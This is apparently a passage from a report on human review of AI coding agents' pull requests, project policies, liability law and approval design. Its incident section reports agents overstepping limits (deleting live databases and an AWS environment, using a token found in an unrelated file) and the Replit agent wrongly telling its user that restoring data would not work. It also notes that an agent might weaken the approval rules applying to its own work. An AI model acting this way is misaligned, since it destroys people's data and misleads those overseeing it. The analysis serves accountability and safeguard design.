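Public records show little human checking of agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in popular open-source projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review of any kind and another 22.6% had been reviewed only by AI agents, so 84% had no recorded human participation. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cited the study's 61.4% as the share without a recorded human review, but that figure leaves out the pull requests reviewed only by AI agents.

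In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. The true shares may be higher, because Duma and colleagues counted a change as unreviewed if a maintainer read and approved it without comment. The comments differed more clearly, with people telling an AI tool what to do next in about a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests, compared with under 2% of those on people's.

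According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merged similar shares of agents' and people's pull requests with no human review (34.5% and 30.5%). The paper also notes that it is unclear who counts as a reviewer. A developer who gives an agent a task and then approves the result is reviewing another author's work if the agent counts as the author, but their own work if the agent is only a tool.

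Reviewers' involvement in agents' pull requests differs greatly between tools. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 79.1% of 364 merged pull requests by agents had neither a round of feedback nor a commit by a reviewer. At least one of these was present in 29 of 49 pull requests by Copilot, but in only 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex.

Sometimes the record doesn't even show that an agent was involved. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology start-up where agents use people's accounts. The researchers had to ask the company's two engineers whether they knew when an agent had prepared a colleague's pull request, because the records did not show this.

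### Project rules

The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, accepts AI-assisted patches. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits a patch to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. That person must also add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code, and an AI agent must not add this line for them.

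The kernel has further rules for bugs that people find with AI. The assistant has to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, and drop the fix if it doesn't work. It must state what it could not build or test, and must never send anything to the maintainers itself. These rules address the complaint from maintainers at curl and elsewhere about unchecked reports.

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tells contributors not to submit changes they cannot defend. They should also disclose which tools they used and, for code that came mostly from a few short prompts, the prompts themselves. Maintainers can ask for more testing, request an explanation or reject the patch outright.

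The Linux kernel's maintainers depend on contributors to be honest about this. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who pushed for the policy, had promised to document it but had not committed to enforcing it.

The QEMU project, whose software imitates one kind of computer on another, adopted a stricter policy. By 2025 it had effectively banned contributions generated by language models, according to LWN. A ban spares maintainers from questioning people who can't explain their patches. David Hildenbrand, a kernel developer, worried that such contributors would just pass the questions on to the AI tool. But Mark Brown, another kernel developer, expected people to use the tools whatever the policy, which is an argument for encouraging them to be open about it. A ban gives contributors who use AI a reason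 to hide it, and if they do, the project loses information it would need to investigate a failure.

For bug reports, curl's agreement to take unchecked AI findings from Anthropic is a third course.

### Three damaged systems

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it came across login credentials that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access token the agent had found in an unrelated file.

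Crane blamed Cursor, whose safety rules the agent had broken, and the hosting company Railway, whose system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Crane also complained that Railway's tokens all gave full access. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the company hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane.

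Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware. Its website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company extended that delay to the interface the agent had used. Before the recovery, drivers had arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent a day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Much of the repair work therefore fell on businesses that had no say in how PocketOS used the agent.

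Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent broke them, because a model can produce a plausible reason afterwards even if it is not the real one. Crane's stronger argument is that written instructions to a model do not enforce anything, so the systems the agent can reach have to enforce the limits.

Permissions were also at issue at Amazon. In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by GeekWire. The newspaper's sources said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong access rights, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. The outage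 affected one service in one region, and Amazon says no customers asked about it. Afterwards, the company began requiring peer review for access to live systems.

The two accounts are largely compatible. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but that it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended. Calling the outage "user error" may be right about who could have prevented it, but doesn't explain why the agent would delete a working environment. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer blaming the user.

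Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted more of the blame in July 2025. The company's agent had deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the program. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it, Fortune (2025) reports. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund, according to SFist (2025). Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones. A refund covers only the price of the tool, which may be far less than a lost database is worth.

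In all three cases, the agent reportedly acted directly on a live system, so no reviewer had a patch to approve or reject. The incidents are good evidence for restricting what agents can access, but they provide little evidence about how well approval works for ordinary patches.

### The law in December 2026

The outcome of the tax dispute would depend mostly on contracts. The shops would claim under their agreement with the billing company, which probably limits how much the company owes them. The billing company would have little chance of recovering that money from the tool vendor.

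EU law is about to become more favourable to injured people. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and Inside Privacy lists software and AI among the products it now covers. Claimants will have better access to a company's evidence. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* explains that courts will sometimes presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, unless the company shows otherwise.

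The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Another firm, Jones Day (2026), found that only about a third of the countries had published draft bills by June, so some may miss the deadline.

Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that its product was sound when sold if an update under its control later made the product defective, or if it failed to supply an update needed for safety. It also cannot exclude this liability in a contract with the injured person. If an agent's patch made a home heater overheat and start a fire, the heater's manufacturer would have to compensate the owner for the burnt kitchen, even if a developer had reviewed the patch carefully.

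But the directive would not help the shops in the tax example, because only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses. The rental firms that lost their bookings could not have relied on it either, because it does not cover data used for business or property used exclusively for business. It also exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. No court has applied the new rules yet, so nobody knows whether the vendor of a coding agent could count as the maker of a defective component.

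The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds security duties for manufacturers of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents and security flaws that attackers are using. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. For a flaw that attackers are using, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

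Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Act will cover products already on the market by then only if their makers substantially modify them later, although the reporting duty applies to old products too. *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, describes a draft amendment that would give standards bodies two more months to write the technical standards that go with the Act, but would not change manufacturers' duties.

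The United States has no equivalent federal law, and the rules vary by state. Courts generally enforce the liability limits in business software contracts, with exceptions for conduct such as fraud. To win a negligence claim, the injured party has to show that someone's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and faulty business software mostly causes losses of that kind. Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the developer who approved the patch would seldom have to pay. If a patch injured someone, however, a court could consider whether releasing it without a proper check was reasonable. A log showing that patches were approved seconds after they arrived would hurt the company's case.

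Rules for safety-critical software mostly concern how a company checks a change, whoever or whatever wrote it:

- **Medical devices.** US manufacturers have to validate software changes, and may need new clearance from the regulator if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
- **Aircraft.** Under the standard DO-178C, developers can use an ordinary tool to write code if they verify its output in full. To skip any of that verification because they trust the tool, they first have to qualify the tool, which means proving that it is dependable enough.
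- **Cars.** The standard ISO 26262 has manufacturers consider whether an error in a tool could cause a dangerous fault and how likely they are to catch it. UN Regulation 156 requires a system for managing updates, including a check on whether an update affects the vehicle's approval.

A language model would be hard to qualify for aircraft software because the same request can produce different code each time. Companies that use one will probably have to verify everything it writes.

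### Approval, rollback and records of origin

Requiring a person to approve every patch is a simple way to ensure that someone is always responsible for the change, but it is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Farrag and Saber cite two studies that predate coding agents, in which only about 14 to 15% of review comments concerned possible defects. Developers also sometimes approve agents' code without fully understanding it.

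The alternative is to reserve people's attention for the patches that need it most. Suppose a share `p` of patches is wrong, a reviewer catches a share `d` of those, and each wrong patch that gets through costs `H` hours to put right. If a review takes `r` hours, it saves time on average when

`p × d × H > r`

If 4% of patches are wrong, and reviewers catch half of those and spend half an hour on each patch, they spend an average of 25 hours for every wrong patch they catch. Reviewing is worthwhile when a missed fault would do more harm than losing those 25 hours. A wrong tax rate in hundreds of shops would do far more harm than that, while a misplaced button on a settings page would do far less.

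Staged release and rollback both reduce `H`. If the billing company first sends its patch to 1% of the shops and compares their invoices with the old version's, a mistake affects a hundredth as many shops. If it can restore the old version within minutes, the damage stops soon after someone notices it. But a rollback cannot recall invoices that customers have already received, or passwords that have leaked. Whether a change needs approval should therefore depend more on how much harm it could do and whether anyone could undo that harm than on how many lines it changes, since a one-line change can set the wrong tax rate.

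Railway applied the same idea when it added its 48-hour delay, which lets customers cancel deletions that were previously permanent. Such a delay protects users even when nobody recognises the danger in advance.

Under graded approval, a mistake in judging a change's risk can be as harmful as a mistake in its code. An agent might also weaken the rules that apply to its own work. To guard against this, Cursor's product applies the old approval policy to any pull request that changes the policy or, if it can't, requires a person to review it. The product also withholds approval when an automatic review finds something a person should look at.

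Approval rules for AI-written code don't cover other ways AI can cause failures. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described a reported email outlining an Amazon executive's plan to require junior and mid-level engineers to get AI-assisted changes approved by someone more senior. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements and said that only one of the recent retail outages had involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. None of the outages involved AI-written code, so a rule about such code would not have prevented any of them.

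Records of a change's origin help explain a failure. Existing systems such as in-toto and Sigstore can prove that a step took place under a particular identity, but as Farrag and Saber point out, they can't prove that a person reviewed the change. A more useful record would name the model and the person who set the task, and list what the reviewer tested. If the reviewer of the tax patch had recalculated invoices for three kinds of shop, for example, the record would show at once that nobody had tried the kind that failed.

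### Blame without control

The most serious objection to holding people responsible for agents' patches is that they may be unable to check the patches. Farrag and Saber apply Elish's term "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It describes how the person nearest an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found a similar imbalance in the terms of generative AI services. All the terms it examined made users solely responsible for outputs, but none explained how users could understand or control the way their inputs led to that liability.

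The objection that it is unfair to hold a person responsible for a machine's patch is strong when that person is an individual developer. Someone who has to approve forty patches a day in unfamiliar code cannot examine each one properly, even if they sign off on them all. The Linux kernel's rule that contributors must answer for their patches is fairer than it may sound, because a contributor who cannot defend a patch is free not to submit it, while an employee with a daily target may not have that choice.

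It is much weaker for the employer. The billing company chose the agent, gave it access, set the developer's workload and decided how fast to release the patch. It could have tested the new tax code on old invoices without anyone reading the code. Making the company pay also gives it a reason to run such tests. The same reasoning applies to tool vendors and hosting companies for the parts they control, such as default permissions and delays before deletion, although their current terms mostly protect them.

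A fair arrangement would hold reviewers responsible only for checks that the company gave them the time, information and authority to make, including the authority to refuse a patch without penalty. If the company wants patches released faster than people can check them, it should record those patches as unreviewed and take responsibility for them itself.
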